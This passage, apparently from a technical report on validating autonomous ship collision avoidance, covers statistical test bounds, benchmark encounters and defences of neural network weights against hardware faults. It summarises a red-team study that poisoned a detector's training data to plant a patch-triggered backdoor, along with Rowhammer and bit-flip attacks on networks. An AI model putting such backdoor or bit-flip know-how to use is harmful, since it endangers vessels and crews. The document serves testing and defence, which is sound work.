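Engineers can prove properties of a small berthing network, but nobody can write down everything that a whole ship must do in traffic. Its cameras, planner and engines interact with wind, waves and the crews of other ships. Developers therefore run the whole system through many encounters and count the failures. If they find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many encounters they ran and how they chose them.

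### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of all encounters, and that testers pick n encounters independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes more encounters.

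| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failure | Encounters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector finds 99% of small boats in time therefore takes at least 299 encounters. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a smaller test, in which a network steering a vessel behaved correctly in all 100 slightly varied head-on encounters and in all 100 crossings from each side. After 100 encounters of one kind without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, and the paper offers no guarantee for more complex traffic.

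The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 applies the same formula to driving distance, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. For a ship allowed one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the formula requires about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years of continuous sailing. The routes must also cover the relevant hazards. If a dangerous failure occurs, the developer may have to change the system and start again.

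A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 encounters and the system's true rate is half that. In 30,000 encounters it will fail 1.5 times on average, so it has a 22% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, testers would need to run about 194,000 encounters and allow up to 12 failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

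Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser-based object detection, counts only frames or recordings that testers can treat as independent draws. Ten minutes of video of one boat, at one image per second, contain 600 images but only one encounter. Treating the images as independent would give a bound of 0.5%, whereas counting the single encounter (n = 1) gives a bound of 95%.

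### The 55 benchmark encounters

The Norwegian classification society DNV has published a set of 55 traffic situations for testing collision avoidance systems. In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues describe how they chose the situations, using past traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the collision regulations interact. Each situation has one to three other ships that the ship under test meets head-on, crosses or overtakes.

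In 2026 the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN ran the navigation software VOYAGER AI through all 55 situations, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026). MARIN added fishing vessels, near-shore navigation, randomly generated encounters and dense traffic taken from AIS records. MarineLink mentions performance scores but does not report how many situations the software passed.

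Even if it had passed all 55 encounters, that would not put an upper bound on its failure rate at sea, because the 55 are not a random sample of real encounters. Nobody knows whether a typical day's traffic is easier or harder than the set. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/55), or 5.3%, which is about one encounter in 19.

The set is still useful for what Pedersen and colleagues call "pre-screening". A system that turns the wrong way in a simple head-on meeting needs new software before anyone spends money on further tests. Passing every test shows that the system can apply each main rule in at least one situation. Because the situations are fixed, testers can also use them to compare two products or to retest one after an update.

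Fixed situations have a drawback, because a small change in speed, course or position can completely change what a navigation system does. Pedersen and colleagues point this out about an older set of 22 situations, which Imazu proposed in 1987, so their software generates variations. The tester chooses the type of encounter, and the program picks a meeting time, a bearing and a speed, then calculates where the other ship must start. If testers draw these values as often as they occur on the ship's own route, and the encounters are independent, the rule of three applies again.

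Someone must then decide whether the ship passed. A program can measure the closest distance exactly, but the regulations also use terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship". Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues argue in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025) that these terms remain hard to convert into explicit criteria, and that experienced testers should spot-check the automatic verdicts. If the scoring program accepts turns that a captain would call dangerously late, even 30,000 passes will not show that the ship turns early enough.

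MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which MARIN used its new method to score two systems on safety, compliance with the regulations and operational performance. One aim was to find out whether such scores are specific and explainable enough to support certification.

### Accuracy per image and safety per encounter

For the detector itself, Bureau Veritas includes a sample evaluation report in its note on machine learning. The limits are only examples.

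| Measure | Sample limit | Sample result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | at least 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | mean of at least 0.75 | mean 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy under a simple adversarial attack | at least 0.85 | mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | at least 0.80 | mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 |

The lowest results in the last two rows miss the limits, although the means meet them. The overlap is the only measure for which the sample specifies that the limit applies to the mean. A developer who copies this table should decide before testing whether each limit applies to the mean or to the lowest result, because the lowest result might come from the condition that matters most, such as low sun. The accuracy of 0.905 is also very close to the limit of 0.90. It would take about 9,300 independent images to show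 with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is above the limit.

The adversarial test uses the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the program calculates which direction of change would increase the network's loss L, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The sample report gives no value for ε. Without one, a limit of 0.85 means little, because at ε = 0 the test is just the ordinary accuracy test. The method also takes only one step, so a network that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each.

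The detection claim is stated per encounter instead of per image because misses of the same boat tend to occur together. Suppose the detector misses a boat in one image out of ten, and five misses in a row put the ship in danger. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the boat in any five images is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If they tend to occur together, the probability of five misses in a row can be much higher.

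Now suppose that 2% of boats have an unusual hull or appear in fog, and that the detector misses these in 90% of images. It misses all other boats in about 8.4% of images, so the overall miss rate is still one in ten. The probability of five misses in a row is about 0.02 × 0.9⁵ = 0.012, more than 1,000 times as high as before. Both detectors would get the same accuracy score and pass the 0.90 limit. To tell them apart, testers have to group the images by boat and count the boats that the detector missed for too long.

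### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation has long set far stricter targets than one failure in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

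They also examined whether developers could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from the bugs they find and fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

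Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, or have strong grounds for confidence before testing starts.

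Redundancy does not solve the problem. Two separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for both, and measuring how often they do so would require the same enormous test. Any fix, including retraining, can also introduce a new fault.

A cargo ship may not need to meet the aviation target. But if it meets ten ships a day, collecting 30,000 encounters at sea would take more than eight years. A simulator can run them much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has eased the old limit on testing. They also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, because what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence. They argue that with enough simulated tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

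### Searching for failures

Most of the time in random testing goes to encounters that the ship handles easily. Testers can instead look for failures deliberately. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims of this kind of testing: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

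In their own experiment, Sitorus and colleagues searched for collisions. They simulated a ship with a simplified collision avoidance system and let a neural network control two other ships. The network could give each of these up to five new waypoints, and it learned by trial and error. It lost no points for a collision and more points for a wider miss. It also lost points for abrupt changes of course, because the researchers wanted plausible manoeuvres. Training took five to six days on 64 processor cores.

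The trained network caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases, and the average over five repeated trainings was 66.8%. The other ships were steering towards the ship, and the network had trained on the same 100 cases, so these figures don't estimate how often the ship would collide in real traffic. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable for any navigator. The developer gets recordings to replay, each of which may show a manoeuvre that the system should have handled better.

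Sitorus and colleagues then changed the system so that the ship avoided others by turning to port instead of starboard. The same attacking network caused collisions in only 19 cases. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of cases. The drop thus occurred largely because the network had not been trained against the new behaviour. A developer who reruns an old search after a software update could easily mistake such a drop for an improvement.

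A failed search for collisions is weak evidence of safety. In one case, none of the three learning methods that Sitorus and colleagues tried could cause a collision, because one attacking ship started too far away and the other was too slow. A different starting position might have led to one.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Rare-event simulation combines a directed search for failures with an estimate of their probability. Suppose one in 1,000 encounters on a route involves a small boat in low sun, and the ship fails in 10% of these and almost never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 10,000, so testers would see about three failures in 30,000 random encounters. If they simulate only encounters with a small boat in low sun, they would see about 100 failures in 1,000 runs. They can then divide the measured 10% failure rate by 1,000 to estimate the overall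 rate.

The general method, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight. If encounter x occurs with probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is only as good as the traffic model behind p. If low-sun encounters are really one in 300, the true failure rate is more than three times the estimate. The method also misses any kind of failure that the testers never sample. Road-vehicle researchers have worked on this longer than shipping has, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites studies of what they call the "curse of rarity".

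Developers can also run fewer tests by using what they already know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for engineers who can state only part of their prior belief. For example, an engineer might be 80% confident that the failure rate is below some value. The method considers every probability distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

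Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the tests should rule out. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above b. After n clean encounters, the confidence that it is at most b is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b at one in 10,000 and ε at one in 100,000, a prior confidence of 80% reduces the number of encounters needed for 95% confidence from about 30,000 to about 17,300, and a prior confidence of 90% reduces it to about 8,300. But the prior belief has to be stricter than the claim. If ε equals b, the two terms in the denominator shrink at the same rate, and no number of failure-free tests raises the confidence above its starting value.

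A single failure can also invalidate the result, because the engineer's 80% might rest entirely on the possibility that the system never fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that vehicle software with machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults.

High confidence in a neural network before testing is hard to justify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that such confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible, but considers data from earlier software versions probably unusable for learned components, because engineers cannot explain how the new version differs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on a more cautious approach, in which vehicles enter service gradually and safe operation at each stage supports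 a slightly stronger claim for the next.

### A red team on the water

These estimates do not cover an attacker, who will deliberately choose the rare conditions. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* sets out RED-AI, a checklist for teams that attack a system with its owner's permission. The team agrees on the scope and rules, gathers information and models the threats, then tries out attacks and judges which are likely in practice. It reports the weaknesses, suggests remedies, and retests the system after the owner makes changes.

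The researchers applied it to Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. Operators steer Bauza remotely. If the connection drops, a camera detector takes over, and the vessel stops if the detector detects an object and otherwise continues. For the riskier tests, the researchers installed the same software on a much smaller craft called Yellow Tin.

In one of the most effective attacks, the team planted a backdoor by poisoning the detector's training data so that it overlooked any vessel displaying a brightly coloured patch. The craft behaved normally until the patch came into view, then crashed into the vessel carrying it. Physical triggers can therefore work on the water, as they can on a T-shirt, at least against a small craft that relies on one camera.

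Attacks that changed pixels in the camera feed were less practical. Small changes lowered the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3, but an attacker would need access to the feed, and anyone with that access would probably find it easier to take over the vessel. Changing a single pixel worked less well than in published experiments with low-resolution images. The team considered one of the most likely threats to be a printed patch that hides a boat from an unpoisoned detector, because it requires no access to the vessel. The team added this patch to the images digitally, so the result does not show how well a printed one would work in spray.

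The team also found weaknesses in how the developers worked. The software had no defences against attacks on the detector and few other sensors to fall back on, and the developers kept no adequate logs. The team built a filter that caught 71% of poisoned images, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

A red team's success proves that an attack is possible, but its failure is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because another team might have succeeded. The rule of three does not apply to red-team results, because attackers do not choose their methods at random.

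### How far a simulator predicts the sea

The RED-AI tests also showed that conditions at sea alter laboratory results. Bright patches worked at greater distances than dull ones, and the sun's position affected both the attack and normal detection. Salt and water drops on the camera housing made the backdoor less reliable, but they also made the detector worse at recognising vessels. Simulating a clean lens would have made both the attack and the detector seem more effective than they were at sea.

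Such errors can easily be larger than the failure rate the simulation is meant to establish. Suppose a system completes 30,000 simulated encounters without failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 10,000. If 1% of real encounters involve salt on the lens and the system fails in half of these, the real rate is at least 0.5%, or 50 times the bound. Running more simulated encounters would not reveal this, because the simulator leaves out salt on the lens.

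Simulators are more trustworthy for testing a ship's planner than its camera detector. The planner needs only positions, courses and speeds, which a simulator can supply exactly, though on a real ship these values contain errors. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of this input. Testing the camera detector requires realistic images of glare, spray and distant hulls, which are much harder to produce.

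Tests can also combine a real vessel with simulated traffic. Those in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* exposed limitations of the vessel's collision avoidance function without endangering the crew. Such tests use a real hull and engines instead of simulated ones, but a camera cannot see a virtual ship, so a detector still needs trials with real boats.

Pedersen and colleagues consider real-life tests necessary to check whether simulated results hold. A shipyard needs far fewer trials for this than for measuring a rare failure rate directly. It can record an encounter at sea, reproduce it in the simulator and compare the results. If the simulator predicts the passing distance to within 50 metres in all of 59 randomly chosen encounters, the shipyard can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 95% of encounters in the same conditions. The comparison should also include the distance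 at which the detector first finds each boat. Trials in calm water don't show that the simulator is accurate in rough seas, so the shipyard has to repeat them across the ODD or restrict the ODD to the conditions in which it has checked the simulator.

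## Protecting stored weights and computation from hardware faults

Sea trials test one set of weights on hardware that works. The ship may then sail for 25 years, during which a memory fault can change a weight, a chip can start to miscalculate, or someone can replace the model file.

### How an installed network becomes faulty

Radiation can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. At sea level the main cause is neutrons, which cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. About 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*).

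Aircraft encounter many more high-energy particles than computers on the ground do. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely, because no burst of solar particles was under way that day. Its *Single Event Upset* reports that the recall after the incident affected about 6,000 aircraft. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that a software update added a function that the aircraft's other computers did not cross-check. The official investigation was still open when he wrote.

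*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a fault-tolerant chip for satellites, gives a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. The 2.6 million weights of NavEYE's detector occupy 83.2 million bits at 32 bits each, so at that rate one bit would flip about every 24 days. The interval should be much longer on a ship because the atmosphere absorbs most of the radiation before it reaches sea level, although the interval also depends on the type of memory.

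Defective chips may be a bigger problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in 1,000 computing chips at Google produces wrong results without any error message. The known bad chips for machine learning gave a median of one wrong output every 45 days of checking (916,000 per billion hours). Many of these chips pass the factory tests and fail early in their service life, so ageing is not the usual cause. Ageing could matter more on a ship, which may keep a computer for much longer than a data centre does.

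Google found only 12% of the defective machines of one type before putting them into service. It found most of the others by testing machines in service and looking for suspicious patterns across many machines. A shipowner with two detector computers has too few to look for such patterns.

Stored files can change. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study that found over 400,000 checksum mismatches on 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. A technician can also install the wrong file, such as the weights for a different camera.

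### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that form a fraction m between 0 and 1. Its value is

(−1)ˢ · (1 + m) · 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign s and fraction m are zero and the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The highest exponent bit has a place value of 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises e to 254 and changes the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

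| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Of the 32 possible flips, 31 leave the weight between −0.5 and 1. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight. The opposite change shrinks it, at worst to almost nothing, which is like deleting one connection out of 2.6 million. *RangeGuard* (2026) shows that a single flip in the fraction never changes a weight by more than half its size.

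A corrupted weight can be harmless even at 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error of Δw in a weight changes its unit's sum by x·Δw, where x is the input, so the error has no effect when x is zero. If x is positive and the weight has become hugely negative, the sum is negative and the unit outputs zero.

In the bad case, the huge value spreads to the next layers and exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The computer then treats it as infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater than a threshold returns false. A program that keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.3 would therefore keep none, and the navigator would see no detections.

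Storing weights as integers limits how much a single bit flip can change them. Suppose an 8-bit network represents weights from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.5/127, or about 0.004. It stores 0.5 as 127. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and gives −1, so the weight becomes about −0.004. The error is about 0.5, the largest a single flip can cause.

However, 8-bit networks usually keep a few numbers in a larger format. The bias b, a constant that each unit adds to its sum, is often a 32-bit whole number. If each step of that number represents 0.0001, flipping its second-highest bit changes the bias by 2³⁰ × 0.0001, or about 107,000. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the effect in the image classifier ResNet18. A random flip in the larger-format numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75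 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

### Measuring the effect with injected faults

Engineers test how a particular detector reacts to a bit flip by flipping a bit in a copy of the network, running test images through it and comparing the boxes with those from the original. They cannot try every bit. If one image takes a millisecond, testing all 83.2 million bits on 1,000 images each would take more than two and a half years.

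Random sampling is faster, but most of its injections flip fraction bits that have little effect. *TreeFI* (2026) uses the weights' values to choose which bits to flip. For a small image classifier, it needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half. Two other sampling methods needed 753,050 injections over about 15 hours and 1,043,629 over about 20 hours.

Averaging over random bit flips can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 100 trials on a small language model in which 0.03% of the bits flipped at random. Most trials hardly affected the model's ability to predict text, but five ruined it. In the severe failures examined, the damaged weights all multiplied one input that reached about 6, while the inputs around it stayed within about 0.2 of zero. The same flip therefore did at least 30 times as much damage in those weights as in weights that multiplied the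 surrounding inputs. An engineer who ran only ten trials would have had a good chance of missing the problem.

Abumandour and colleagues tested six image or speech classifiers and four language models. The median accuracy of most networks barely changed after 64 bit flips spread at random over all the stored numbers. The exception was a small speech classifier that keeps 9.7% of its bits in the larger format. Its accuracy fell to chance in a third of the runs.

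These experiments change only stored numbers, but a particle can also hit the circuits that do the arithmetic. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed graphics processors (GPUs) running object detectors and an image classifier to neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The beams were hundreds of millions of times as intense as natural radiation, and the tests covered the equivalent of more than 380,000 years at sea level. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. A single particle often corrupted a whole block of results.

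The team then tried to reproduce the beam results in software, injecting more than 35,000 faults. For the detector YOLOv3 in 32-bit arithmetic, single bit flips caused harmful errors far less often than the beam did. A realistic mixture of faults caused 8.66 times as many harmful errors as single flips, which was close to the beam result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports this. In its simulations of a GPU's circuits, which took over three million computer hours, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. A shipyard that injects only single flips will therefore overestimate how well its detector copes with a faulty processor.

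### Deliberate bit flips since 2019

Random bit flips are mostly harmless, but an attacker can choose the harmful ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a search for the bits whose change would increase a network's loss most. *TBT* (2019) showed that a few chosen flips could plant a backdoor in a network after installation, so a scan before installation would miss it.

These attacks assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. In practice they relied on Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Only some cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip, so *DeepHammer* (2020) restricted its search to bits that could be flipped in the targeted memory. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues planted a backdoor this way on real hardware.

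Planting a backdoor requires precise bit flips, which Rowhammer rarely produces. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that are vulnerable, and notes that unintended flips nearby can damage the network so badly that the detector obviously does not work.

Until 2025, researchers had shown the Rowhammer effect only in the memory of ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended it to a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight bit flips in the four memory sections they tested, and none on two other GPU models. In the worst of 50 attempts with different weights, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%. Flips in fraction bits changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points in any of the five networks tested.

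The eight flips correspond to 16 per gigabyte, and the number then rose quickly. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) reached 758 per gigabyte on the same card, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached between 72,000 and 377,000 on four models.

NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence, but with it switched on, GPUThor still caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. The attack could also give an ordinary program full control of the host computer. It caused no bit flips on the newer cards and other memory types that the team tested.

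Abumandour and colleagues showed in November 2026 that an attacker can succeed without knowing the weights or having test images, using only the network's structure. The attacker can corrupt any of the biases and similar numbers, because nearly any large error there does damage. On a real server, the attack brought the median accuracy of all ten networks to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

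All these Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the computer that holds the network, usually in the same physical memory, so sending false AIS messages or showing the camera a pattern is not enough. Another method uses electromagnetic pulses and requires equipment close to the chip. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a single pulse turned about 1.3% of the affected 32-bit weights into NaN and made others enormous, while 8-bit weights stayed within their normal limits.

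### What is likely aboard a ship

A Rowhammer attack makes most sense on a rented computer that several customers share. A ship's detector normally runs on its own computer, with software from one supplier. An attacker who can start a program there can probably also replace the model file, alter the boxes before they reach the navigator, or shut the detector down, all of which are easier than flipping bits and have more predictable results. No Rowhammer attack on a ship appears to have been recorded.

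The risk is higher if the detector shares a computer with other suppliers' applications, or if an onshore neural network that helps remote operators runs in a public cloud. A shipyard can avoid most of this risk by keeping other programs off the detector's computer.

Random faults can occur without an attacker, but they are rare on any one ship. If one computing chip in 1,000 silently miscalculates, a fleet of 500 ships with two chips each would have about one bad chip. If that chip processed one image per second, it would spoil about one image in 3.9 million at Google's median rate. A single spoiled image is usually harmless because the next one follows a second later. A changed weight is worse because it affects every image until the computer reloads the file. A chip that always fails on the same kind of input could also cause the system to repeatedly fail to detect the same boat.

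On this evidence, a wrong or replaced model file deserves attention first, followed by lasting memory changes and defective chips, with Rowhammer last if the computer is dedicated. This order is a judgement, because nobody seems to have published fault rates for neural networks on ships.

### What each defence catches and costs

#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. In a small example, three check bits protect four data bits, and each covers a different group of positions. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks gives its position, and the memory flips it back. An eighth bit lets the memory detect two flips but not locate them. Three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere, so the memory flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. GPUThor exploited such miscorrections. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip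 Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) notes that a single particle can also upset several neighbouring cells.

On the A6000, the check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a slowdown of 3–10% in machine learning programs. Both losses are small for a detector that processes one image per second. The protection is optional on this card, so the installer has to make sure it is on.

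Error correction does not protect the arithmetic. In the neutron tests, it reduced silent errors in three networks by only 14–22%. For the detector YOLOv1, the share of silent errors that changed the detected objects rose from 8% to 61% with error correction. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to error correction removing mostly harmless errors, which cannot fully explain the rise. For every 100 silent errors without correction, there were 79 with it, so the number of harmful ones would have risen from 8 to about 48. Chance or differences between the test runs probably contributed.

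#### Signed files and secure start-up

A signature on the model file reveals any change to it, but only if the program that checks the signature is genuine. In a secure start-up, the chip uses a built-in key to verify the first program that runs. That program verifies the operating system, which then verifies the detector and its weights.

The signed data should identify the ship, the camera and the version. Otherwise the computer would accept genuine weights meant for another ship, or an old version with a known weakness. Managing the keys is most of the work, since checking a 10.4-megabyte file takes a fraction of a second. The check does not detect changes made after the file has been loaded into memory.

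#### Periodic checksums

A program can catch those changes by recalculating the hash of the loaded weights every few seconds and comparing it with the approved value. A plain sum would find most random changes, but it stays the same if one weight rises by 10 and another falls by 10. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also detects changes that cancel out in the sum.

Checking NavEYE's detector every five seconds means reading about 2 megabytes per second, a negligible load. The check has to include the biases and scaling factors, where Abumandour and colleagues found most of the danger. It also has to read the copy the processor uses, because hashing the copy in main memory does not reveal a bit flip on the graphics card.

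*SANAI* (2026) uses a secret key to calculate check bits, which it stores in the weights themselves. Protecting 24.8% of a classifier's weights kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the stored bits in the protected layers flipped. The test assumed that the weights carrying the check bits stayed intact, but an attacker might alter those too.

#### Limits on activations

The developer can record the largest value that each layer produces on ordinary images and have the program reduce anything above that limit to the limit itself. If the limit is 20, a corrupted value of 10³⁸ becomes 20, and the resulting error stays small. This requires one comparison per value. The limit must be high enough for rare scenes such as sun glare, and the program should treat NaN as an error instead of passing it on.

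Limits on values help floating-point networks most. They did not lower the success rate of Abumandour and colleagues' attack on any of six 8-bit networks, because 8-bit arithmetic already cuts off values at nearly the same point as the limits do.

#### Checking the arithmetic

Processing an image twice on the same chip reveals errors that occur only once, but not changed weights, and a defective chip may produce the same error both times. A second computer solves both problems but doubles the hardware cost. With three computers, the majority can outvote a faulty one and the system can continue without interruption. A variant that needs fewer resources triples only the most important weights and takes a majority vote on each, as in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025). Daniels used a similar technique for the landing gear software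 of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data.

Matrix checksums cost much less than a second computer. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes them as a way to detect and correct errors without relying on hardware alone. Suppose a layer has inputs 5 and 6, and two units with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Before installation, the developer adds the weights in each column to get 4 and 6. Combining these sums with the inputs also gives 4·5 + 6·6 = 56. If the chip calculates 41 instead of 39, the outputs add up to 58 and the program raises an alarm.

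The same comparison catches a weight that has changed since the developer stored the column sums. In a layer with 64 units, it adds about one multiplication for every 64 the layer already does. With floating-point numbers, the two totals differ slightly because of rounding, so the program has to tolerate small differences and will miss errors that small. The comparison also doesn't cover later steps, such as choosing the boxes or calculating bearings.

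#### Fault-aware training

Developers can also flip bits at random during training, so that the network learns to work despite them. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) applies this method to small image classifiers. The method needs no extra onboard hardware, but it gives no alarm when a fault occurs. A network that tolerates random flips may still fail when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. As with any retraining, the network must then be tested again.

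### A combination for random and deliberate changes

| Defence | Random flip in a loaded weight | Chosen flips in loaded weights | Replaced file | Defective chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flip per block | Can fail | No | No |
| Signed file, secure start-up | No | No | Yes | No |
| Periodic SHA-256 hash | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the approved hash | Rarely |
| Activation limits | Reduce large errors | Unreliable | No | Reduce large errors |
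| Matrix checksum | Yes, if the error is large enough | Usually | No, if the attacker also replaces the column sums | Yes, for matrix arithmetic |
| Second computer, same network | Yes | Yes, if only one is hit | No, if both load the file | Yes |
| Fault-aware training | Reduces the effect | Unreliable | No | Might reduce the effect |

No single row covers all four columns, but a signed file with secure start-up, error-correcting memory, a periodic hash and matrix checksums do so together. For a small detector, none of these needs many resources. A second computer can replace the matrix checksums and also covers the code that selects boxes and calculates bearings.

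When a check fails, the computer should discard its latest results, reload the signed file and run a stored image whose correct boxes are known. If the boxes it produces are wrong, the fault is probably in the chip, and the ship has to treat the camera detector as lost. Under the example claim for altered weights, the alarm could take up to ten seconds. A ship and a boat closing at 6.2 metres per second would use up 62 metres of the 1,100 metres of warning distance in that time, so the developer should add 62 metres to the required range.

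An attacker who controls the operating system can disable these checks or make them read an unaltered copy of the weights. Against such an attacker, restrictions on who can install and start programs matter more than the checks.

Adding a second or third computer with the same weights does not protect against a learned mistake, because every copy misses the same boats and comparing their outputs shows no difference.

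Hand-written software can fail in the same way. In 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently, injuring over 100 people. According to SIDC, investigators found that one of three sensor units had sent false readings and that a design limitation in the flight control software let those readings trigger the dive. Every computer that ran this software had the same limitation.

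## Handling false sensor data and unsafe outputs in operation

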